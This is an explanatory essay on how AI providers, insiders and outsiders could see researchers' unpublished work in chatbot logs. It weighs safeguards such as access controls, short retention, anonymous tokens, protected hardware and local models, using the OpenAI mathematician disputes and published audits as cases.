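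Thom was suspicious mainly because of the method the model chose. He says most specialists expected an answer to come from the mathematics of quantum games, and he was surprised that Astra took the less popular route that he and Kun had developed. But they had published that route, and a model that has read the literature and can try many approaches with little effort may follow one that specialists consider unpromising. Thom has not claimed to have proof that his conversations played any part.

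Such coincidences should also be common. Suppose a company announces ten results, that 40 specialists have discussed each problem with its chatbot, and that one in ten of them was pursuing the approach that worked. Forty people would find that a new proof resembled their private conversations, even if the company had never used those conversations. A complaint like Thom's is a good reason to ask for records, but the resemblance alone can't show what happened.

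### Removing names does not hide a rare project

Neither dispute involved re-identification. Buckmaster and Thom both used the services and raised their concerns publicly under their own names. Neither has shown that OpenAI misused anything, and Buckmaster wrote that he was "not accusing anyone of anything". The cases do show that removing their names from the logs would have given them little protection.

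If Buckmaster is right that almost nobody else was working on forced blow-ups for the Euler equations, a specialist who read a Codex session on the subject with the account name deleted might think of four people: Buckmaster, Alpöge, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Picking one of the four takes only two bits of information, and the session itself might narrow the choice. For example, if it treated the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as somebody else's, only Buckmaster and Alpöge would remain. The rumour led OpenAI to the right two people within days, without a log.

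The mathematicians worried mainly about their ideas, and removing names would not have eased that worry either. "De-identification may remove a name", Thom wrote, but it does not remove an idea's intellectual content.

### What users cannot check

Users can see their chat history and privacy settings, but not which conversations a provider selected for training, how it cleaned them, or which model versions were trained on them. In both disputes, only the company whose conduct was in question had that information.

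Some mathematicians want OpenAI to disclose more. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics department blog, asks the company to document which agents and training data it used, what prompts it gave the agents, and when. TNW lists similar missing information, including the products and plans that the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and the agents' logs.

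The agents' logs would help most with the question of access. OpenAI says that its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. No person could read them all, but a search could find where the successful method first appeared and whether the agents took it from a published paper. The logs would not settle the question about training, because a model does not record where it learned something. For that, OpenAI would have to search its training data for passages from the drafts. Finding none would not fully answer the question if the company had kept only ratings or summaries derived from the conversations.

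The lack of evidence also hurts a provider that has done nothing wrong. OpenAI could not prove its innocence simply by publishing its training data, which may contain other people's conversations. Even if all its denials are true, they might not persuade the people they were meant for. By October, *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026), from the German science press office, reported that mathematicians feared their inputs had flowed into the models' solutions and that the companies denied it. According to its summary, the experts advised researchers to think about data protection.

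A handful of disputes cannot show how often providers benefit from private research. These became public because the mathematicians were well known, the results were famous and OpenAI announced them itself. A doctoral student whose idea reappeared in an ordinary model's answer to a stranger would probably never find out. But suspicion also spreads easily once a dispute is in the news. Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that all the laboratories read users' chats and copy their ideas every day. Smithsonian Magazine repeats the remark without citing evidence for it.

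### Employees who misused their access

Insider misuse is different from training on users' data and from the contractor review of conversations that OpenAI itself organises. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over that review, alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy while "strangers" at other companies read millions of conversations. Their complaint is about consent. Buckmaster and Thom have not accused any individual employee of opening their conversations without permission either.

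In the clearest court case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager who had handled media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia in August 2022. In return for money and a luxury watch, he had looked up email addresses, phone numbers and other private account information of critics of the Saudi royal family. A judge later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

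Prosecutors also charged an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia soon after Twitter's managers confronted him. He did not stand trial, so the charges remain allegations.

This case resembles that of a researcher or journalist who writes under a pseudonym. The critics' accounts were public, but the Saudi government lacked the information behind them. An employee could open an internal tool and read a phone number, so nobody had to compare writing styles or search for clues. At an AI company, an insider with similar access might also find the person's questions, drafts and sources.

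In 2010, Google dismissed an engineer who, according to the news site Gawker, had opened the accounts of several teenagers he knew and looked at contact lists, chat transcripts and call records. Google confirmed that it had dismissed him for breaking its internal privacy rules, and said that a limited number of employees would always need access to such systems to run them. The evidence is weaker than in the Twitter case because no court examined it and most of the detail comes from one news report.

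The Google engineer started with people he already knew and wanted to read what they had written, whereas Abouammo started with public accounts and wanted to know who was behind them. A scientist with a rival at a provider has more reason to fear the first kind of search. The rival needs only the scientist's name and an account registered under it, so an invented account name would make the search much harder.

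Neither case shows how often employees at AI companies misuse their access to user data. Twitter and Google ran different services, with the internal controls of an earlier decade, and misuse becomes public only if somebody detects it and then reports or prosecutes it. The Google engineer was easy to catch because, according to Gawker, he let the teenagers know what he had seen. Someone who read a competitor's unpublished proof and said nothing would give no such warning. At Twitter, the lookups took place in 2014 and 2015, but prosecutors did not announce charges until November 2019.

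## What access controls, data minimisation and other safeguards prevent

Abouammo managed media partnerships at Twitter, and he could pass on private details of Saudi critics because the company's internal tools showed them to him. A company can block that kind of access by restricting who may open which records. It can also keep fewer records, or build its service so that it never learns who asked a question. These safeguards stop different people, and some of them don't restrict the company itself.

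### Access controls

Under the principle of least privilege, employees can open only the records their jobs require. At an AI company, someone who handles refunds would see payments but not conversations, and a partnerships manager would see neither.

Some staff need to read conversations, for example to find out why a model gave dangerous advice. Under purpose-based approval, an engineer requests particular conversations, gives a reason, and loses access when the job ends. Many companies also require a second person to approve each request. An employee who wanted to read a rival's drafts would then have to invent a reason and convince a colleague of it, or find an accomplice.

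A provider can also store identities apart from content, with names, email addresses and payment details in one database, conversations under random labels in another, and the list that connects them open to only a few people. This works well against an insider who starts with a name, like the Google engineer who opened the accounts of teenagers he knew, but less well against one who starts with an interesting transcript, since Li's search agent needed only the text.

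A provider's software can record who opened which conversation, when, and for what stated reason. Someone independent has to review these records, or a team could excuse its own lookups. Random checks mostly catch people who look often. If a reviewer examines a random 5 per cent of all lookups and recognises every improper one, an employee who makes 60 improper lookups has about a 95 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but one who opens a single competitor's account has a 5 per cent chance. The single lookup is the bigger danger for researchers, because one account can hold a year of unpublished work. A provider could reduce this danger by telling account holders whenever an employee reads their conversations, since account holders know who their rivals are.

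The evidence that access controls work is mostly indirect. The Twitter and Google cases show what employees did when they had broad access, but companies rarely publish how many improper lookups their rules prevented. The rules also tend to weaken in emergencies, when engineers need powerful "break-glass" access to repair a failing service. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that limits on such access are exceptionally difficult to enforce while somebody is using it. An administrator backing up a failing server might accidentally copy users' data, and criminals try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access.

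These safeguards make support and repairs slower, and a small company may not have enough staff to provide an independent approver.

### Why these rules do not bind the company

Managers can change the access rules they write. If they order a team to find out who is behind a critical audit of their model, the team has an approved purpose and a willing second approver, and the lookup is logged as legitimate. A court order has much the same effect, because the staff who carry it out are doing their jobs.

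The same limit applies to Google's Private AI Compute, which has much stronger controls than most systems and runs Gemini models for phone features on specially protected servers. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine it, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found that a rogue administrator would have to subvert Google's central authorisation system, its key store or its AI chips. Google runs each of these under separate procedures meant to stop any one insider from compromising it. But the company "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose users' data, for instance by authorising a modified server that sent copies elsewhere. The consultants thought this unavoidable and knew of no commercially reasonable precaution that Google had missed. Their finding is fairly credible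 because it limits the privacy promise of the company that paid for the review.

### One research project in two logs

Data minimisation can also restrain the provider itself, at least for past conversations. Once the provider has actually erased a conversation, neither new managers nor a court can recover it from the provider.

Suppose a hydrologist is investigating whether a mine pollutes nearby wells, and wants to keep the investigation secret until the paper comes out in February. The hydrologist uses a chatbot under an invented name and has about 20 conversations a month. On 1 December a thief copies the provider's logs, which contain no names. The table compares an ordinary log with one from a provider that erases conversations after 30 days, records only the date of each session, and gives every session a new random label.

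| What the hydrologist did | Ordinary log on 1 December | Minimised log on 1 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January: asked about wells near a named river | Present | Erased |
| May: asked about a rare isotope method | Present, under the same label | Erased |
| September: attended a conference in Chile | Working hours shift for a week | Erased, and never held exact times |
| November: asked for help with statistics | Present, under the same label | Present, with its own label |
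| November: pasted in the paper's abstract | Present, under the same label | Present, with its own label |

The ordinary log gives the thief about 220 conversations that share a label. If 200 researchers work on that river, one in ten of them uses the isotope method, and one in 20 of those was in Chile that week, one person is left. The minimised log contains about 20 of the hydrologist's conversations, mixed with everybody else's, and the question about statistics could have come from almost anyone.

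The abstract in either log will still lead the thief to the paper's authors in February. In the ordinary log, the shared label then links the hydrologist's name to all 220 conversations, while in the minimised log the name is linked only to the conversation containing the abstract.

In *Access Granted, Privacy Lost*, Ellis and Lin (2026) argue that the small signals some systems give off whenever someone logs in or sends a message can reveal who that person is once somebody links them over time, even if the signals are sparse and encrypted. Rounding log times to the day hides working hours and time zones, but it also makes faults harder to trace.

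Changing the labels on sessions protects the user only if the provider destroys the list that connects the labels to accounts. Even then, the provider can try to regroup the sessions by content, as Pham and colleagues did with moderate success on coding sessions. A service that cannot link a user's sessions also cannot offer chat history or memory.

A short retention period does not help if a court suspends deletion, a tracker has already copied the conversation's title, or the provider has already trained a model on the text.

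### Proxies and tokens that cannot be linked

An anonymising proxy hides the user's account from the AI provider, but the proxy's operator may then hold both the user's identity and the prompts. In a February 2026 essay, Ken Liu of Stanford and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan, who created the Open Anonymity Project, described a way around this called unlinkable inference. In Brave's podcast interview *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, they explain that neither the provider nor the intermediary should be able to tell who sent a prompt, and that the intermediary should not see the prompts or replies.

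Someone still has to pay for the model, and payments are usually linked to a name. Augmented Mind's short profile *Ken Liu* lists blind signatures among the project's techniques. A blind signature lets a seller approve a token without seeing it. In the standard RSA version, the seller publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by n. The numbers are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original.

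1. The user picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the seller m × rᵉ.
2. The seller takes the payment and raises what it received to the power d. The result equals mᵈ × r.
3. The user divides by r, which leaves mᵈ, the seller's signature on m.
4. Later, the user sends m and mᵈ with a prompt through a relay. The service checks that raising mᵈ to the power e gives m, and that nobody has spent m before.

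For example, let n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2. The user multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the seller the remainder, 7. The seller signs it using d and returns 28, which the user halves to get 14. The service later receives 5 and 14, and confirms that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The seller can't connect the 7 to the 5, because for every valid token some value of r would have produced a 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out d.

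Cryptography hides who bought the token, but the provider still sees the prompt. Liu gives the example of a user who uploads a CV and then begins an hour of therapy. Removing the metadata doesn't help much in that case, because the content identifies the person. It helps more with a question about where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, which many people could have asked and which is sensitive only when linked to a name.

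A researcher can safely use a relay to ask for help with a common statistical test, but not to send a draft about a rare enzyme, because the text itself could identify them. Rewriting the draft first would probably not help much, judging by the tests of Pham and colleagues. A relay with blind tokens therefore stops an insider who looks up accounts, or a thief who steals them, from identifying the researcher, but it only slows down a provider that compares texts.

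Someone who can watch the whole network might also match users to prompts by timing. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) proposes funion, a system for this case in which users later fetch their results from storage on the network. In its proof, an observer tries to tell which of two users submitted which job. If each result goes only to the person who requested it, the observer can succeed only by defeating the anonymity network that carries the messages. Networks of this kind usually delay messages to mix them together, which would be tiresome in a conversation with dozens of turns.

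### Protected hardware

Protected hardware hides the text of a prompt, which a proxy leaves readable even though it hides the sender. The processor sets aside an isolated area, encrypts its memory and keeps even the machine's administrators out. Before the user's device sends anything, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The device compares the fingerprint with a published list and encrypts the prompt so that only the approved software can open it. Even if a researcher pasted an entire draft into such a system, nobody at the company should be able to read it.

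Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes requests from the AI features on its devices. Its servers have no remote login and no general logging, and they delete each request after answering it. An outside company's relay hides the user's network address, and blind-signed tokens authorise requests without identifying the user's account. Apple also publishes every version of the server software so that security researchers can examine it.

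Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), researchers outside Apple, reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and found that it uses the published protocol. Each device holds one long-lasting ticket and a supply of one-time tokens, and attaches a token to each request. But every token has an extra value that ties it to the ticket. The server that answers the request receives the ticket and the token and, judging by the source code, the extra value too. It could therefore link requests from the same device, which would recreate a pseudonymous account.

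This doesn't reveal a name, and Apple gives all three items only to the server that processes the request. Still, the finding shows that a promise of unlinkable requests can depend on one field in a data structure. Apple has released only part of the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the compiled programs from it, so they must take those programs apart to check them.

Google's version adds relays run by outside companies, anonymous tokens and a public ledger of software fingerprints. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that users' data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google", a stronger claim than its auditors made. At the launch in November 2025, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, though Google plans to allow this. The auditors also found that timing might identify particular relay users in some conditions. They rated this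 hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users hides any one person.

Meta's Private Processing system was first used to summarise WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited it before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the servers loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run a program that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. Because of another flaw, someone who broke into a server once could have impersonated it indefinitely.

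Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely, including these two, and four partly. It did not fix eight minor ones and explained why. It is encouraging that Meta made these fixes before launch, but Trail of Bits expects other companies' systems to have similar flaws.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also lists two flaws in the anonymity layer, where changing the system's keys could have exposed users' identities. This is probably because a blind signature hides a person only among others who use the same key. If Meta had given one journalist a key that nobody else had, every token signed with it would have pointed to that journalist. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper updated in October 2026, phones now fetch the relay's public keys from an outside company, Fastly. Another outside company, Cloudflare, holds the log of approved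 software.

The owner of a data centre can also attack its hardware. Researchers built a device that captures the data passing between a processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the parts cost under $1,000, and that the attack, TEE.fail, defeats recent protections from Intel and AMD as well as the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that designers gave up resistance to physical attacks so that the protections would cause almost no slowdown. An ordinary employee would find it hard to carry such a device into a guarded data centre unnoticed, but the company running the data centre could install one.

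Dividing control of an AI service between companies would make it harder for either to read users' requests without the other's help. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how, from 2026, some of Apple's AI requests run on Google's servers with Nvidia chips. Google has the machines but cannot approve software for them. Apple controls the software and keeps a public ledger of the machines. For parts that an attacker could use to extract data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent vendors. It introduced these protections gradually during a preview in summer 2026.

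Protected hardware also covers only what happens inside it. Cryptography Engineering's *The future of Siri* gives the example of an AI agent that reads a user's recent conversations to plan a business dinner, then has to send information to outside websites to find a restaurant and book a table. A research agent that searches the literature has the same problem, because the search engine receives the idea even if the AI company does not.

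### Encrypted computation and local models

In theory, a provider could run a model without ever seeing the prompt, even inside a chip. One method splits the data between companies. Suppose part of a prompt is the number 7, and the user sends 20 to one company and −13 to another. If the model multiplies by 3, the companies return 60 and −39, which the user adds to get 21. Each company sees only a number that looks random. With homomorphic encryption, a single company can do such calculations on encrypted data.

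Language models also contain steps that are much harder to divide up than multiplication, and these make the methods slow. Anderson and colleagues point out that both methods can handle simple jobs such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. They expect practical systems to work on readable data for the foreseeable future. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes a compromise called Talaria, which keeps the sensitive steps on protected hardware and gives the cloud company disguised data for the rest. It argues that earlier methods all failed to combine privacy for the model, good answers and reasonable speed.

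A researcher who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer leaves no log for a provider or insider to read, because the prompts never leave the machine. Somebody who seizes or hacks the computer can still read the chat history, and a program built around the model may send data out unless the user turns that off. The main drawbacks are the price of hardware and weaker answers. Liu thinks open-weight models can already handle most personal questions, leaving perhaps ten or twenty that need a stronger model. Researchers probably have more of these difficult questions than most people.

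Liu proposes combining a trusted local model with an unlinkable relay. The local model would read the researcher's files, decide what a stronger remote model needs for the task, and send only that through the relay. This depends on the local model correctly identifying which details could reveal who someone is, and the experiments with redaction show how easily software gets that wrong.

The table sums up how far each safeguard goes against the provider as an organisation, an insider and an outsider who obtains records.

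| Safeguard | Organisation | Insider | Outsider | Evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access controls | No | Mostly | Little, if a thief steals a staff login | Past misuse; audits that companies paid for | Slower support and repairs |
| Short retention | Yes, once data is gone | Yes, once data is gone | Yes, once data is gone | Sound in principle, but courts can suspend it | Lost history and evidence |
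| Coarse times and changing labels | Weakly | Partly | Partly | Content still groups some sessions | No memory; harder fault-finding |
| Relay with blind tokens | Hides the account, not the text | Mostly | Mostly | Proofs for tokens; linking tests show the limit | Fees; trust in the relay |
| Protected hardware | Mostly, unless it attacks its own machines | Yes, if well built | Yes, if well built | Audits found serious flaws, and companies fixed many | Few services; little abuse investigation |
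| Encrypted computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mathematical proofs | Far too slow for large models |
| Local model | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they get the computer | No provider receives the prompt | Hardware; weaker answers |

### What providers lose without logs

Abuse detection depends on the same linking of sessions that exposes researchers. Someone planning to poison a reservoir might split the work into questions that look harmless one at a time, and the provider would notice only by reading them together. Anthropic used Clio to find networks of automated accounts that sent similar prompts. If the service had no accounts and gave every session a new label, those networks would have looked like unrelated users.

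Some controls work without identifying the user. Apple's system limits how many tokens each device can get and can block a device's ticket without learning whose it is. Benhamouda, Raykova and Seth, in *Anonymous Counting Tokens*, describe tokens that a client can obtain only once per message and that nobody can later link to the client. Using the date as the message limits each client to one token a day, and the scheme can also support other limits. Such limits would stop someone from flooding a service, but not from asking one dangerous question a day.

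Abuse control can also weaken anonymity with little benefit. Apple includes the device's ticket in each encrypted request so that it can act against abuse later, and the extra value is for checking that a token came from that ticket. Dittmar and colleagues swapped in tokens from another computer and the requests still worked, so Apple's servers were not making the check, and users bore the risk of linking without the protection the check was meant to provide.

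Safety filters can run inside protected hardware. Google checks the model's replies there, and Meta designed its system so that the company cannot learn what its filters decided, even from the amount of traffic they produce. A filter can refuse an answer, but if the company cannot read the conversation, nobody can investigate afterwards or warn a possible victim. OpenAI could not have reported Darren Zhou to the authorities if it had been unable to read his conversations. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company cannot see what users asked. If a chatbot gave many people the same harmful advice, the company might never notice.

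Deleting logs can also hurt researchers. Buckmaster and Thom wanted to know whether OpenAI had used their conversations, and a provider that had erased everything could not prove or disprove that it had. A doctoral student accused of letting a model invent data might need the log to show who did the work.

### Keeping evidence without keeping conversations

Settling a dispute like Thom's mostly requires a record of what the provider did with the conversations. The provider could erase the text and keep that record in storage that it cannot alter.

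1. When a conversation ends, the provider computes a fingerprint of the text together with a random number. It gives the user the text and the number, and sends only the fingerprint to an independent body, such as an auditor.
2. Whenever an employee, a research agent or a training program opens the conversation, the provider's software adds an entry to the independent record.
3. The provider erases the text after 30 days, unless the user asks it to wait because of a dispute.
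4. If a dispute begins later, the user shows the saved text and number to the independent body, which recomputes the fingerprint and finds the matching entries.

The random number stops anyone with the fingerprints from testing guesses about what a conversation contained. The user's copy now counts as evidence, because a changed copy would produce a different fingerprint. With such a record, Thom could have learned whether a training program had opened the conversations, and OpenAI could have supported its denial without publishing anyone else's data.

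A dishonest provider could leave entries out, so the record is only as reliable as the software that writes it. Protected hardware could help by releasing a conversation only to software that has already made the entry. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to public funding decisions, using attestation to make the process accountable while keeping the model secret. The components exist, but combining them for conversation logs remains a proposal. The record would also reveal when somebody used the service, so it should include only approximate dates and no account names.

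Abuse teams would need an exception for conversations that their filters flag. Providers could keep those longer and let only a few approved people read them, while erasing the rest. This rule would hurt security testers and scholars of extremism most. Letting them register their research in advance would help those who don't need to be anonymous to the provider.

### What universities and researchers can choose today

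A university can buy business accounts, whose data OpenAI does not use for training by default, and ask for contract terms few individuals could negotiate, such as short data retention, notice of legal demands and a right to see the access records. For sensitive work, it could rent protected hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a verifiable policy listing the approved model, software and instructions. Anthropic has published a technical approach to the same problem.

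A university can also run open-weight models on its own computers, which makes it the provider. Its administrators may know the researcher and the researcher's rivals personally. It would need the same controls as a company, including a reviewer from outside the computing department.

Individuals have fewer options, and the best choice depends on whom they want to keep out. A mathematician worried about priority can use an account that excludes their chats from training, work on the central idea with a local model, and keep dated copies of everything. A scholar of extremism can send common questions through an unlinkable relay. The Open Anonymity Project's chat service was free at the time of the Brave interview, though Liu expected it might have to start charging.

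A journalist protecting a source could use Meta's Incognito Chat, which runs on Private Processing. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that not even the company can read the conversations, and that messages disappear by default. As of August 2026, some questions about verifying this remained open, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). Apple's system is better documented publicly, but when Dittmar and colleagues tested it, it offered specific tools, such as text summaries, rather than general chat.

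An ordinary temporary chat gives less protection. ChatGPT's version keeps a chat out of the history and memory, which helps against someone who picks up the user's phone. But the prompts still reach OpenAI with the account attached, so it shouldn't reassure anyone hiding from the provider. Chi calls it "completely a scam" for this reason, which is too harsh.

People who audit an AI company have the hardest choice because they need that company's model and cannot use a local one instead. They can pay through a relay, open a new session for each test, and avoid wording and projects they have used under their own names. If the tests resemble each other, the company may still notice that one person is running them.

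The hydrologist is in a better position because a local model can read the drafts and the well data, and a relay can carry general questions about isotope statistics to a stronger model. The abstract should stay on the hydrologist's own computer until February.
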